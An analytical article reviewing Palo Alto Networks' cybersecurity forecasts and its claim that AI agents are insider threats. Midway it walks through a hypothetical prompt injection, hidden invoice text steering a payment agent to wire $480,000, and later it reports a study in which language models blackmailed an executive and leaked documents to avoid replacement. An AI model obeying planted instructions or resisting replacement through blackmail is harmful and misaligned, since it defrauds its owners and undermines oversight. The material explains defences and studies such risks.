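# Palo Alto Networks' yearly cybersecurity predictions and its claim that AI agents are insider threats

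## The company and its forecasts up to 2025

Palo Alto Networks is an American cybersecurity company based in Santa Clara, California. Late each year, its staff publish predictions about the coming year's attacks and how organisations will defend themselves. The 2026 edition described AI agents as a potent new "insider threat", a term security teams usually apply to people.

In the press release for that edition, Palo Alto Networks (2025) said it had more than 70,000 organisations as customers and four lines of business: network security, cloud security, security operations (watching an organisation's systems for signs of attack) and AI. When an intruder gets into a client's systems, the company's threat intelligence and incident response group, Unit 42, contains the attack, finds out what happened, helps to restore operations and, if the client decides to pay, negotiates with the extortionist.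 Many of the company's figures come from Unit 42's case files. Wendi Whitmore, the company's Chief Security Intelligence Officer, gave the executive's statement for the 2026 edition, and the founder, Nir Zuk, gave the one for the previous edition. The company sells defences against the attacks it counts and predicts, which is a reason to check its predictions but not to dismiss them, since few outsiders see so many break-ins.

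### Agents, credentials and insiders

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as email, databases or payment systems. A chatbot can draft a letter about a refund, while an agent can also look up the order, pay the refund and send the letter. The agent has to log in to a system for each of these steps. A machine identity is a credential that lets software log in, such as a service account, key or certificate. Most machine identities belong to ordinary programs like a nightly backup job, so the number of machine identities cannot be used as the number of agents.

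Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. A backup program, for example, should be able to copy files but not approve payments. Organisations often break this rule. Palo Alto Networks' *2025 Unit 42 Incident Response Report* found that attackers exploited excessive privileges in 41% of attacks. The rule matters even more for AI agents because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where an AI model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The model receives the user's request and the document it is working on as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from content. A sentence hidden in an invoice could lead an agent to forward a customer list if the agent has access to one.

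Insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to an organisation harms it, whether intentionally, through carelessness or because an outsider has taken over their account. Unit 42 has documented cases of each. In Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2025* (2025), the group described North Korean operatives who took engineering jobs under stolen or synthetic identities and did the work while stealing source code and client data. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) describes a careless administrator at a medical technology firm who downloaded a malicious copy of an administrative tool from a spoofed website. The link reached a colleague with broader access rights, and ransomware followed. In an account takeover case, the criminal group Muddled Libra persuaded a service provider's help desk to open a privileged account, and within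 40 minutes it controlled a second account with rights across the whole domain.

How common insiders are depends on which of these one counts. Unit 42 classed about 5% of its 2024 cases as insider threats. It almost certainly didn't include every hijacked account, because identity-based techniques, such as logging in with stolen credentials, accounted for 65% of initial access in its cases the following year.

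### Predictions from 2013 to 2021

The forecasts go back at least to 3 January 2013, when Danelle Au wrote in Palo Alto Networks' *Security Prediction for 2013 and Beyond* that the trend would "certainly be more data center attacks". Au gave no figure, and it is hard to say what could have proved the prediction wrong. Au also remarked that only a few years earlier hardly any business had owned a data-centre firewall, a product the company sold.

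The 2014 edition was bolder. IT Brief New Zealand's *Top 13 Cyber Security predictions for 2014* (2013) printed all thirteen items, which covered topics such as mobile devices, cloud computing and control systems, but not AI. One item was unusually optimistic. Palo Alto Networks' *2014 Predictions* (2013) forecast a "measurable reduction in the time it takes to detect a breach" and gave much of the credit to the next-generation firewall, the company's main product. The post gave no detection time for 2013 to serve as a baseline. Unit 42 has since reported that dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends inside before discovery, was 26.5 days in 2021, 13 in 2023 and 7 in 2024. The forecast was right about the long-run direction, but these figures don't show whether detection time fell in 2014.

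The sales interest was even clearer a year later, when Palo Alto Networks (2014) placed an invitation to learn about its Enterprise Security Platform directly above the list of predictions for 2015.

The company did better on ransomware, the malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In a December 2015 Twitter chat, Ryan Olson of Unit 42 said that a grandmother might pay $500 for lost photos but companies would pay more for lost intellectual property (Palo Alto Networks, 2015). By 2024 the median payment in Unit 42's cases was $267,500. Its clients are large organisations, so the typical victim probably pays less, but the forecast was clearly right about the direction. Palo Alto Networks' *2017 Cybersecurity Predictions* (2017), published on 4 January, made a more specific forecast that a successful ransomware attack would cause downtime in critical infrastructure. That year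 brought the WannaCry, NotPetya and BadRabbit outbreaks. Security Today's *Preparing for 2018* (2017) described them as taking companies offline for days and sometimes weeks, but also as mostly destructive and not truly ransomware. The forecast was nearly right, since long outages did occur, but they hit companies in general and came mostly from malware that destroyed data instead of holding it for money.

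In Palo Alto Networks' *2018 Predictions & Recommendations* (2017), Olson predicted that software supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a trusted program before it reaches its users, would become more frequent and more severe in 2018. He listed one earlier case for each year from 2015 to 2017, the last of them the Ukrainian accounting program that spread NotPetya. Three cases are a thin baseline, but most of the early predictions had none. The danger was real, and SolarWinds, the 2020 compromise of a widely used network-management product, became the standard example. However, neither SolarWinds nor the earlier cases show that 2018 was worse than 2017.

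Palo Alto Networks' *2016 Predictions* (2015) had fourteen items, including one on the accountability of executives, but none named AI. For 2017, the company's experts sorted their forecasts into "Sure Things" and "Long Shots". Palo Alto Networks' *2017 Cybersecurity Predictions* (2016), a post on cloud security, listed AI as a Long Shot, predicting that security teams would use machine learning to anticipate threats and to let security policies configure themselves. The next Long Shot, in hindsight the more interesting of the two, was that attackers would subvert automation through insecure programming interfaces, where software logs in to cloud services with keys and temporary passwords. Those keys are machine identities, but the post did not connect this forecast to the one about AI.

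Palo Alto Networks' *Predictions* blog category has no entries between January 2018 and October 2024, though forecasts did appear elsewhere on the company's site. In a company post from January 2021, Anand Oswal listed machine learning and 5G among the year's trends in network security. SC Magazine had already conceded, in *Five highly unofficial IT security predictions for 2014*, that year-end predictions seldom offer much beyond foregone conclusions, but it saw value in them as a way to take stock of the present.

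### The 2025 edition

Palo Alto Networks published its predictions for 2025 in two parts. On 14 November 2024 it issued seven predictions, several of which were about the market more than about threats (Palo Alto Networks, 2024). It predicted that customers would move to a single unified data security platform, that large incumbents would have more success with AI than start-ups, and that enterprises would widely adopt secure browsers. The company is a large incumbent that sells a unified platform and a secure browser. A companion post, *2025 Predictions*, listed "platform unity" first among the pillars of success for the year. The company also expected AI to do most of the work of detecting and responding to attacks, more attention to AI's energy use, and a closer alliance between chief information officers and chief marketing officers.

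The remaining prediction, on quantum computers, was fairly restrained. Palo Alto Networks said that practical attacks on widely used encryption were not yet feasible but probably would be within a decade. Until then, it expected state-backed groups to step up "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which they steal encrypted data and keep it until a machine exists that can read it. It is almost impossible for outsiders to check whether they did so in 2025, because the theft looks the same whatever the thief plans to do with the data.

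A week later, in Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Predicts the Year of Disruption and Other Top Threats* (2024), Unit 42 named 2025 the "year of disruption". Organisations would see an increase in attacks that halt business, and a rise in "mega breaches that take entire enterprise networks offline". It also predicted that:

- generative AI would speed up every stage of an attack, with data theft as little as 25 minutes after the break-in in some incidents;
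- ransomware gangs would use AI to automate parts of development, targeting and perhaps negotiation;
- demands in the tens of millions of dollars would continue, and gangs would reinvest the proceeds in better methods;
- ransom payments would nevertheless decline, as more victims became able to restore their own systems;
- states would plant themselves in energy, water, transport and health systems so as to disrupt them later;
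- attacks through suppliers would grow, with third-party vendors and the major cloud providers as favoured ways in.

The forecast about speed came with a claim of attacks "over 100x faster" in three years. Unit 42 put the average time from break-in to data theft at nine days in 2021 and two days in 2023. Two days is 2,880 minutes, about 115 times the 25 minutes expected for the fastest cases in 2025. The factor thus compares an average with the fastest cases, which makes the change look much larger than a like-for-like comparison would. In February 2025, the company gave the same figure of 25 minutes as the result of a controlled experiment by Unit 42's own researchers.

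The forecasts now had AI helping both attackers and defenders. The seven predictions had AI analysts working for defenders, while Unit 42's post treated AI almost entirely as a weapon. The post mentioned agents once, as something attackers might build for autonomous attacks after several years of development. Palo Alto Networks went further on the edition's landing page, where it expected most advanced cyberattacks to use AI by 2026 and adapt instantly to whatever defenders did. Unit 42's review of its 2025 cases still described attackers as early in their adoption of AI. Neither the seven predictions nor Unit 42's post suggested that an attacker could take over an organisation's own agent, an idea that appeared in the next edition.

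### Was the forecast "proven true"?

When it released that next edition in November 2025, Palo Alto Networks said its prediction of a "Year of Disruption" had "since been proven true". The only evidence it gave was that 84% of the major incidents Unit 42 had investigated that year resulted in operational downtime, reputational damage or financial loss. A week later, Albanese (2025) repeated the claim on the company's blog, in *2026 Predictions for Autonomous AI*, without the 84% figure.

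Palo Alto Networks had forecast an increase, however, and the 84% figure cannot show one without the previous year's figure, which was higher. In February 2025 the company had reported, in the same words, that 86% of major incidents in 2024 resulted in downtime, reputational damage or financial loss.

A drop of two percentage points is too small to show a decline. Unit 42 handled more than 500 major incidents in the first period and more than 750 in the second. If one treats these as random samples, the standard error of the difference is also about two points, so the best reading is no change.

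The company could have made a better argument from the number of disruptive incidents, which rose from roughly 430 to roughly 630 if the 84% applies to the larger caseload. But the caseload depends on how many victims hire Unit 42, and its clients' incidents spread from 38 countries to more than 50 over the same time. The increase could come from more attacks, more business for Unit 42, or both. The periods may also overlap, because KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* dates the later cases from October 2024 to September 2025.

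The share is also likely to be high in any year, because every case had escalated until the client's own security team called for help, and an incident that serious will usually have cost somebody money. Financial loss alone is enough for a case to count, whereas the forecast was that entire networks would go offline. Unit 42 also dated the turn to deliberate disruption to 2024. Its forecast appeared in late November of that year, when it already had most of the year's cases on file, so it was closer to a description of 2024 than to a prediction of something new.

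A proper test would count the breaches that took whole networks offline in 2024 and in 2025, using the same definition for both years and preferably covering all organisations, not only Unit 42's clients. The company did not provide such a count with its claim. Unit 42's yearly reports contain other measures for both years, which allow a rough check of several of the company's forecasts.

| Measure in Unit 42's cases | 2024 | 2025 |
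|---|---|---|
| Downtime, reputational damage or financial loss | 86% | 84% |
| Time to data theft, fastest quarter of cases | within 285 minutes | within 72 minutes |
| Data theft in under one hour | 19% | 22% |
| Median time to data theft | about 2 days | 2 days |
| Extortion cases with encryption | 92% | 78% |
| Victims able to restore from backup | 49.5% | about 41% |
| Median ransom payment | $267,500 | $500,000 |
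| Cases involving data from cloud-hosted applications | 18% | 23% |

Unit 42 was most accurate about speed. The fastest attackers became about four times faster, although the median theft still took two days. Its forecast about recovery did badly, because fewer victims could restore from backup and the median payment nearly doubled. Part of that forecast could still be right if fewer victims paid but those who did paid more.

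The evidence on disruption is mixed. Encryption, the usual way to lock victims out of their own systems, became less common in extortion cases, and Palo Alto Networks reported several in which victims kept their access and the attackers relied on the threat of exposure. But judging by cases involving cloud-hosted applications, supplier compromises, which also cause disruption, became a larger part of the caseload. Unit 42 described customers who had to pause changes and cut off integrations while they found out whether a supplier's breach had reached them.

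## November 2025: the six predictions for 2026 and the insider argument

Palo Alto Networks published its edition for 2026, *6 Predictions for the AI Economy*, on 18 November 2025, with an introduction by Whitmore. Its premise was that companies would go beyond using AI as an assistant and hand whole tasks to agents, from sorting security alerts to building financial models. Five of the predictions are about what could go wrong when they do, and the other is about quantum computers.

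| Subject | Most checkable forecast for 2026 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Live deepfakes of executives become indistinguishable from the real person, and one forged command sets off a chain of automated actions | A documented fraud of this kind |
| Agents as insiders | Attackers stop making people their primary target and go after AI agents | The share of attacks that begin with an agent |
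| Poisoned data | Attackers corrupt the data that AI models learn from, in order to plant hidden backdoors | Confirmed cases, though a successful attack leaves little trace |
| Executive liability | The first major lawsuits hold executives personally liable for what "rogue AI agents" do | Court records |
| Quantum-safe encryption | Governments issue the first major mandates for a dated migration plan, and a public milestone moves the threat from ten years away to three | Published mandates and expert estimates |
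| The browser as workplace | Organisations have to adopt security controls inside the browser itself | Adoption figures for 2025 and 2026 |

The lawsuit forecast is the easiest to check, but it doesn't specify whether a filed suit is enough or a court has to find an executive liable. Such cases usually take years, so a judgment within 2026 was unlikely. In the quantum forecast, the word "first" is doubtful because the US National Security Agency had already set migration dates for national security systems in 2022. For the browser forecast, the company reported that traffic to generative AI services had risen by more than 890%, to about ten times its earlier level. That figure measures AI use but not how many organisations already had browser controls.

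Overall, Palo Alto Networks predicted that 2026 would be the "Year of the Defender", when defenders would "finally and decisively pull ahead" of attackers. It named two outcomes that could prove this: an autonomous platform stopping the first major AI-driven global attack within minutes, or insurers offering significantly cheaper cover to organisations with fully autonomous security operations. The first would be weak evidence, because defenders can stop one large attack and lose to many others, and the news would probably come from the vendor whose platform stopped it. Cheaper insurance would be better evidence because insurers lose money when they misjudge risk, although premiums also fall when insurers compete for customers.

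### The argument in steps

The insider claim is in the second prediction. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies will deploy AI agents in very large numbers in 2026, partly to make up for a shortage of 4.8 million security workers.
2. These agents run all the time, their owners trust them, and they often hold broad access.
3. An attacker can turn an agent with a single prompt injection or through tool misuse, in which an agent uses a permitted tool for a purpose its owner did not intend.
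4. Attackers will therefore target agents instead of people.
5. Companies will respond by buying AI governance tools, above all an "AI firewall" that checks what agents read and do while they run.

The company still supported using agents. It called embracing autonomy "the only path to success" and warned only against doing so without security.

### How many agents?

The launch material gave different descriptions of what outnumbers human employees by 82 to 1. The edition's introduction refers to "machines and agents", and its first prediction refers to machine identities. Whitmore's statement in the press release referred to "autonomous agents". Albanese did the same on the company's blog and linked the figure to a press release from CyberArk, an identity-security company that Palo Alto Networks was then buying. Scully (2025), one of the company's regional architects, wrote of "machine agents"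 in the column *The AI economy arrives*.

The source supports only the version about machine identities. For CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025), a market research firm surveyed 2,600 security decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees and found 82 machine identities for every human. The release describes AI agents as an emerging risk but gives no count of them. Whitmore's statement therefore presented a count of machine identities as a count of agents.

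Palo Alto Networks' later *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of 2,930 decision-makers in March and April 2026, reported 109 machine identities per human, 79 of which belonged to AI agents. If that is right, agents now hold most machine identities, contrary to the usual assumption that ordinary programs do.

The two surveys are hard to reconcile, however. In the new figures, 30 machine identities per person do not belong to agents. If few of the original 82 belonged to agents, the number of ordinary identities fell by more than half in a year, although CyberArk's respondents had expected identities to double. For that number not to have fallen, at least 52 of the 82 must already have belonged to agents in early 2025, which seems far too many. The respondents may have counted differently. At the 2026 average, a company with 1,000 employees would have 79,000 agent identities,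 and few companies can count such things precisely. One agent can also hold several identities, so the figure of 79 per person is not a count of agents.

Palo Alto Networks wrote that Gartner, a market research company, expected 40% of enterprise applications to feature task-specific agents by 2026. Gartner did make this forecast, but Palo Alto Networks cited the wrong source. Its footnote leads to a Gartner (2025) press release on security spending in the Middle East and North Africa, where the only 40% figure is a predicted fall in security incidents caused by employees. The forecast comes from an August 2025 release, in which Gartner (2025) expected the share to rise from less than 5% to 40% by the end of 2026, or "up to 40%" in a more cautious passage. This is a share of applications, not of companies, and an application can include an agent that nobody switches on. Gartner also warned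 that people often mislabel simple assistants as agents.

Still, the first step of the argument is well supported. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) reported on a survey of 1,500 large organisations, 58% of which leaned more towards exploring agents with minimal supervision than towards considering them too risky for large-scale adoption. By spring 2026, 99% of the organisations in Palo Alto Networks' survey said they used agents. That survey included agents that only summarise meetings, so it is better evidence of wide adoption than of wide autonomy.

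### How much access?

In the full edition, Palo Alto Networks wrote that agents hold "the keys to the kingdom" if someone configures them badly. In the press release, it left out that condition and described these agents as having privileged access.

The survey evidence fits the careful version of the argument better. In the 2026 survey, 40% of AI agents had access to organisational data such as financial records or customer details, compared with 40% of all machine identities and 42% of human employees. The measure is crude, since an agent that can read one folder counts the same as one that can read every customer record, but it does not support the idea that agents are unusually privileged.

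There is better evidence that organisations trust agents too easily. In CyberArk's survey, 88% of respondents said their organisation applied the term "privileged user" only to people, even though 42% of machine identities had privileged or sensitive access. Extra checks for privileged users would then miss many of the accounts that need them. The problem is somewhat worse because agents run constantly. Activity at three in the morning can reveal a hijacked employee account, but it is normal for an agent.

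### One planted instruction

The third step depends on prompt injection, a real weakness of current models. The damage depends on what the agent can do afterwards, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose a company lets an agent read suppliers' invoices and pay them. The company receives 400 invoices a month, 60 of them for more than $1,000. An attacker sends an invoice for $900 and adds, in white text on a white background, that the supplier has changed banks and that an outstanding balance of $480,000 must go to the new account today. An employee who opens the file sees an ordinary invoice, but the agent also reads the hidden text and, on this occasion, follows it.

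If the agent has unlimited payment rights, the $480,000 leaves the company's account within seconds, and the company doesn't find out until somebody next checks the books.

If the agent could pay at most $1,000 at a time without a person's approval, the hidden line would still fool it, but the $480,000 transfer would have to wait, and an employee could ask why a $900 invoice had led to it. The attacker could instead ask for payments of $950, which need no approval, but would need 506 of them to reach $480,000. A daily limit of $5,000 would allow only five such payments, worth $4,750. A company that also checked its accounts after every five working days would lose at most $23,750, about 5% of the original sum.

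These limits require the company to handle 60 approvals a month, and the approvals offer no protection if an employee clicks through all of them without looking. But the limits don't depend on the model detecting the attack. They apply the principle of least privilege, which is much older than AI agents.

The example also shows that prompt injection and tool misuse, the company's two routes for co-opting an agent, are steps in the same attack. The attacker gains control through the injection, and the agent then misuses its payment system. An agent can misuse a tool without any attacker, but then nobody has co-opted it. Each of the company's examples of damage (secret trades, deleted backups and a stolen customer database) requires an agent with access to the right system, so one injection is enough for all three only if a single agent has access to all of those systems.

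### Agents instead of people?

Palo Alto Networks wrote that adversaries "will no longer make humans their primary target". This does not follow from the earlier steps. A valuable target draws attackers away from other targets only if it is also easy to reach, and people were still easy to fool in 2025. Muddled Libra, for example, got its privileged account by persuading a help desk.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the company's first prediction, that attackers will use deepfakes of executives to deceive employees. Attackers might aim some of those fakes at agents, but the company expected executives themselves to be unable to tell a real command from a forged one. Attackers would have little reason to perfect such fakes if people were no longer worth attacking.

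Many attacks would be hard to classify as attacks on either people or agents. If an attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password and then tells the employee's agent to export the customer list, both the person and the agent are targets. Attackers were far more likely to add agents to their list of targets, and a company would need to prepare for that too. The edition forecast a "surge" in attacks on agents but gave no 2025 figure to measure it against.

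### The demand for governance tools

The company described its AI firewall layer as "the only thing capable of stopping machine-speed attacks". The payment limits in the invoice example are a counterexample, because they stop the large transfer no matter how fast the agent works.

A filter alone can also be a weak defence, because an attacker needs to fool an agent with unlimited payment rights only once. If an AI firewall catches 90% of planted instructions, an attacker who sends ten different invoices has about a 65% chance of getting at least one past it, assuming the attempts are independent (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

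There is still a reasonable case for such tools because some kinds of access are hard to limit. A customer-service agent needs to read customers' records, and it can leak one in a single message. Checking messages before they are sent could prevent that. Many organisations also lack simpler controls. In Palo Alto Networks' 2026 survey, 91% believed they could rapidly contain a compromised agent. *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1* (2026), also from Palo Alto Networks, reports that only 37% could revoke an agent's credentials, and the others would probably struggle to contain one quickly.

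Palo Alto Networks used a different figure to show the lack of preparation in 2025, saying that only 6% of organisations had an advanced AI security strategy. A footnote in *6 Predictions for the AI Economy* attributes this figure to the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University. However, the figure does not appear in the part of Reuel's chapter on how companies manage AI risk, where one would expect to find it.

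The likely source is BigID's *AI Risk & Readiness in the Enterprise* (2025), a survey by a data-security vendor. Its wording is almost the same, and it gives the share as 6.4%. Palo Alto Networks' footnote dates the AI Index to 18 April 2025, while BigID announced its survey on 4 June in *New Study Reveals Major Gap Between Enterprise AI Adoption and Security Readiness* (2025). We can't be certain, because Help Net Security's *AI is here, security still isn’t* described another survey, of 102 security leaders, in which 6% had a comprehensive AI security strategy.

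If BigID was the source, the 6.4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In BigID's survey, 6.4% was about 15 of 233 respondents, who answered "full visibility and control" when asked how well their organisation understood the risks of AI models and exposed data. Another 24.5% said they had AI-specific security strategies in place, which is probably a better starting point for estimating how many organisations had a strategy.

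Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security vendor Netskope distributes, supports the general point that few organisations were well prepared. It found that 7% of organisations had an advanced level of AI governance and that 91% learn what an agent did only after it has acted. Governance is broader than security, though, so the 7% does not confirm the 6%.

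### Is an agent an insider?

An AI agent partly fits the definition of an insider threat because it has authorised access and can use it to do harm, but the definition usually refers to a person. The closest human case to a co-opted agent, one that an outside attacker has steered into working for them, is a hijacked account.

Unlike a thief with a stolen password, an attacker who co-opts an agent never logs in. Security staff can look for a thief's login from a strange place or an unknown device, but a co-opted agent uses its own credentials from its usual server, so only its actions are out of place.

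Norm Hardy named this problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. He described a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission told it to write its output to the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file. "Confused deputy" describes the invoice agent more exactly than "insider" because it doesn't suggest disloyalty. "Insider threat" is easier for executives to understand, and it leads to some of the right measures, such as narrow access, activity logs and a second person to approve payments, but background checks and the threat of dismissal don't apply to AI agents.

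Other security vendors have also broadened the term. Fortune (2026) quoted Sébastien Cano, an executive at Thales, as saying that insider risk "is no longer just about people" and now includes automated systems that companies trusted too quickly.

### Agents that misbehave without an attacker

Palo Alto Networks also used the phrase "rogue AI agent", which suggests a different danger: a misaligned agent that acts against its owner's wishes with no attacker involved. The company did not separate this case from that of an agent co-opted by an attacker. It listed "goal hijacking" among the things a rogue agent is capable of, although hijacking normally requires an attacker, and in its lawsuit forecast it referred to rogue agents and "the resulting data or model theft". Almost everything else in the insider prediction describes co-opted agents.

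A filter that looks for planted instructions does nothing against a misaligned agent, because there are none to find, but a payment limit works whether the agent is misaligned or following planted instructions.

The best-known evidence on misaligned agents comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In June 2025, five months before the predictions, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs Could Be Insider Threats*. They placed 16 language models from several developers in fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them send emails on their own. In the main experiment, the model read company emails showing that an executive was about to have it replaced and was having an affair, but nobody told it to use this information.

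Many of the models tried blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. Direct instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not end it.

These percentages do not estimate how often a company's agent would turn on its owner. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement or reach their goals, and put the compromising emails where the models would find them. They knew of no such case in real use. The models may have noticed that the setting was artificial, but this probably did not inflate the results. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of runs when it stated that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. The experiment shows that a model can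 act like a malicious insider without an outsider directing it.

Later training reduced this kind of behaviour, at least in tests. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to give people advice on ethical dilemmas. The model then almost never misbehaved in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on cases similar to the test also improved the score, but the improvement did not carry over to separate audits. A company choosing an agent should not rely on a good score alone, because the model may have learned little more than how to behave in that test.

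## Early 2026: press coverage and the products behind the claim

Within weeks of the November 2025 predictions, newspapers and trade sites began repeating the claim that AI agents are insider threats. Most of what they published came from Palo Alto Networks, so the number of articles is a poor guide to how many people had checked the claim.

### How independent was the coverage?

The least independent articles repeated the company's press release. On 30 December 2025 the Bangkok Post published *AI cyberthreats set to multiply in 2026* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025), which listed the main threats the company predicted for the year and quoted Whitmore's prepared statement, including the mistaken ratio of 82 agents to each human. The article had a reporter's byline, so readers could easily have assumed the newspaper had checked the figure.

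Other articles made their origin clearer. *Palo Alto completes CyberArk acquisition* (2026), in the Australian trade magazine Technology Decisions, has the company's name in the byline. Columns by regional staff, such as Scully's *The AI economy arrives*, are also company text, but readers can see who employs the author.

Jessica Lyons of The Register interviewed Whitmore for an article published at the start of January 2026, and at least three other outlets then summarised it. Whitmore was the only executive featured in these four articles. Techzine, a European technology site, later interviewed another Palo Alto Networks executive. Neither the three summaries nor the Techzine interview includes a count of attacks carried out through agents.

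### Whitmore's interview with The Register

Whitmore described benefits as well as risks. SC Media's *AI agents shape up to be leading insider threat this year* reports Whitmore's view that agents can help security teams by fixing code, scanning logs and handling alerts. Today's General Counsel's *AI Agents Are an Emerging Insider Risk Companies Can’t Ignore* (2026) adds that agents already compare a company's own threat intelligence with public signs of attack, and may later fix problems or close alerts without human involvement. Security teams are short of staff, so they have good reason to want this automation. Whitmore also said that organisations were under pressure to deploy agents faster than anyone could review their security.

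Her main worry was what she called the "superuser problem", in which an agent can end up able to do almost anything on a system because its owners keep adding permissions without oversight. Permissions that each look reasonable can be dangerous in combination. An agent that sorts security alerts, for example, has to read logs, which often contain text that outsiders typed. If the agent can also close alerts, an attacker could plant an instruction in a log entry telling it to dismiss the alert about the attacker's break-in.

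Whitmore also warned of future "doppelganger" agents that would approve transactions or contracts on an executive's behalf. Two months earlier, in its November release, Palo Alto Networks had used the term "CEO doppelgängers" for deepfakes of executives made by outsiders. A doppelganger agent fits the insider claim much better because the executive has given it authority.

It would also weaken payment limits, which rely on a person to approve large transfers. If that person has handed approvals to an agent, the attacker only has to fool a second agent, perhaps with the same invoice. Companies that want to keep this protection would have to reserve some approvals for people.

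The accounts differ on whether Whitmore recommended least privilege. This Week Health's *AI Agents Emerging As Biggest Insider Threat, Says Palo Alto Security Leader* (2026) credits her with the advice. Today's General Counsel mentions least privilege in a passage of its own for lawyers, alongside audit trails and who is responsible when an agent causes harm. SC Media leaves it out. The advice is sound, and a company can start following it with its existing access settings.

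### From "potent" to "biggest"

The company's predictions had called agents a "potent" insider threat. In January, Today's General Counsel reported that Whitmore considered them a "significant" one, and SC Media's article called them a "major" internal risk. Two headlines used stronger words, "leading" in SC Media and "Biggest" in This Week Health, and both attributed the claim to Whitmore. The text of This Week Health's item used "significant".

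None of these accounts quotes Whitmore using a superlative, so "biggest" comes from the headlines. Agents can be a significant insider threat even if people remain a much larger one. To be the biggest, they would have to cause more harm than careless employees, malicious employees and hijacked accounts, and nobody in this coverage made that comparison.

Techzine's *AI agents are the perfect insider* contains the strongest version of the claim. It says Palo Alto Networks believes the threat is "potentially even greater than the risk posed by humans". This is the reporter's paraphrase of the company's view, not a quotation from Helmut Reisinger, its chief executive for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, whom Techzine interviewed. The interview took place after mid-February 2026, since it describes the CyberArk purchase as recently completed and another deal, confirmed in mid-February, as still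 open.

Reisinger called an agent "a perfect insider" because it "doesn't need sleep." Servers also run around the clock, so the risk of prompt injection is a stronger argument for treating agents as insider threats.

Some of the figures in Techzine's coverage also differed from the originals. The site described 72 minutes as the fastest data theft the company had documented, but in Unit 42's report a quarter of cases were at least that fast. It also cited Stanford University for the claim that only 6% of AI deployments worldwide had appropriate security. The company's original figure, which probably didn't come from Stanford, was a share of organisations, and one organisation can have hundreds of deployments. Reisinger correctly described the CyberArk ratio as one of machine identities, and expected agents to raise it.

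### A product for each remedy

The predictions recommended several kinds of defence, and Palo Alto Networks sells all of them.

| Remedy in the predictions | What it is for | The company's product |
|---|---|---|
| "AI firewall" at runtime, discovery of agents, red-teaming (attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses) | Agents that an attacker could co-opt | Prisma AIRS |
| Identity security | Forged commands and misused credentials | CyberArk's products, now the basis of the Idira platform |
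| Data security posture tools, which find sensitive data and check who can reach it | Poisoned or exposed data | Cortex Cloud |
| Secure browser | Leaks and attacks in the browser | Prisma Browser |

Palo Alto Networks even used similar wording for its identity security prediction and the product behind it. The November release called for "securing every human, machine and AI agent". When the company completed its purchase of CyberArk three months later, Palo Alto Networks (2026) said it could now secure every identity, "human, machine, and agentic".

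The match between the company's products and its recommended remedies is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because the company sells enough products to match almost any sensible list of remedies. Its claim that only an AI firewall could stop machine-speed attacks is better evidence, since it rules out cheaper measures.

Palo Alto Networks used the insider claim as sales material. Its e-book *AI Agents as Both Third-Party Risk and Insider Threat* says that more than 75% of organisations plan to deploy AI agents within three years and that one in ten has risk registries and dynamic authorisation for them. The 75% figure is hard to reconcile with the company's own survey from the same spring, in which 99% of respondents said they already used agents. The company may have meant more autonomous agents in the e-book. If so, the market for securing them mostly did not exist yet when the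 company was advertising to it.

### What the company bought

CyberArk was by far the largest purchase. Palo Alto Networks completed the deal on 11 February 2026, and Tech Monitor put the price at $25bn in *Palo Alto Networks closes $25bn acquisition of CyberArk*. CyberArk's shareholders received $45 in cash and 2.2005 Palo Alto Networks shares for each share they held. Because most of the payment was in shares, its dollar value depends on the date used to price them.

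According to TechInformed, chief executive Nikesh Arora said a "wave of AI agents" was behind the push to secure every identity. But in its announcement the company also cited a problem that had little to do with agents, reporting that 75% of organisations said outdated and overly permissive rules governed their human identities. CyberArk had sold controls on administrators' accounts long before companies used AI agents, and those controls would be worth buying even if the insider prediction were wrong.

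Several smaller deals had more to do with agents. In mid-February the company confirmed that it planned to buy Koi, an Israeli start-up that monitors agents on employees' computers and other devices. On 29 May it completed its purchase of Portkey, whose software sits between applications and the AI models they use. Palo Alto Networks' list of releases gives the purpose as "to Secure AI Agents". The company had introduced Idira earlier that month. Its other large purchase of the winter, Chronosphere, cost $3.35 billion and closed on 29 January, but it monitors how software performs and relates only indirectly to agents.

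On 1 September the company announced in "Palo Alto Networks Acquires Console to Agentify Security" (2026) that it had bought Console, which helps organisations run agents across their operations. Palo Alto Networks now sells agents as well as protection against them, so it benefits if the insider claim makes customers worried enough to buy protection, but not so worried that they stop using agents.

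The most recent deal is the most interesting for the argument about AI firewalls. On 18 November 2026, exactly a year after the predictions came out, the company agreed to buy Applied Compute for $4.5 billion in shares. Applied Compute helps businesses adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, to their own data. Riley (2026) reported in *Palo Alto Networks bets $4.5B on AI startup Applied Compute* that investors had valued the start-up at $3.25 billion earlier the same month. Palo Alto Networks expects to complete the purchase between February and April 2027, if regulators approve it.

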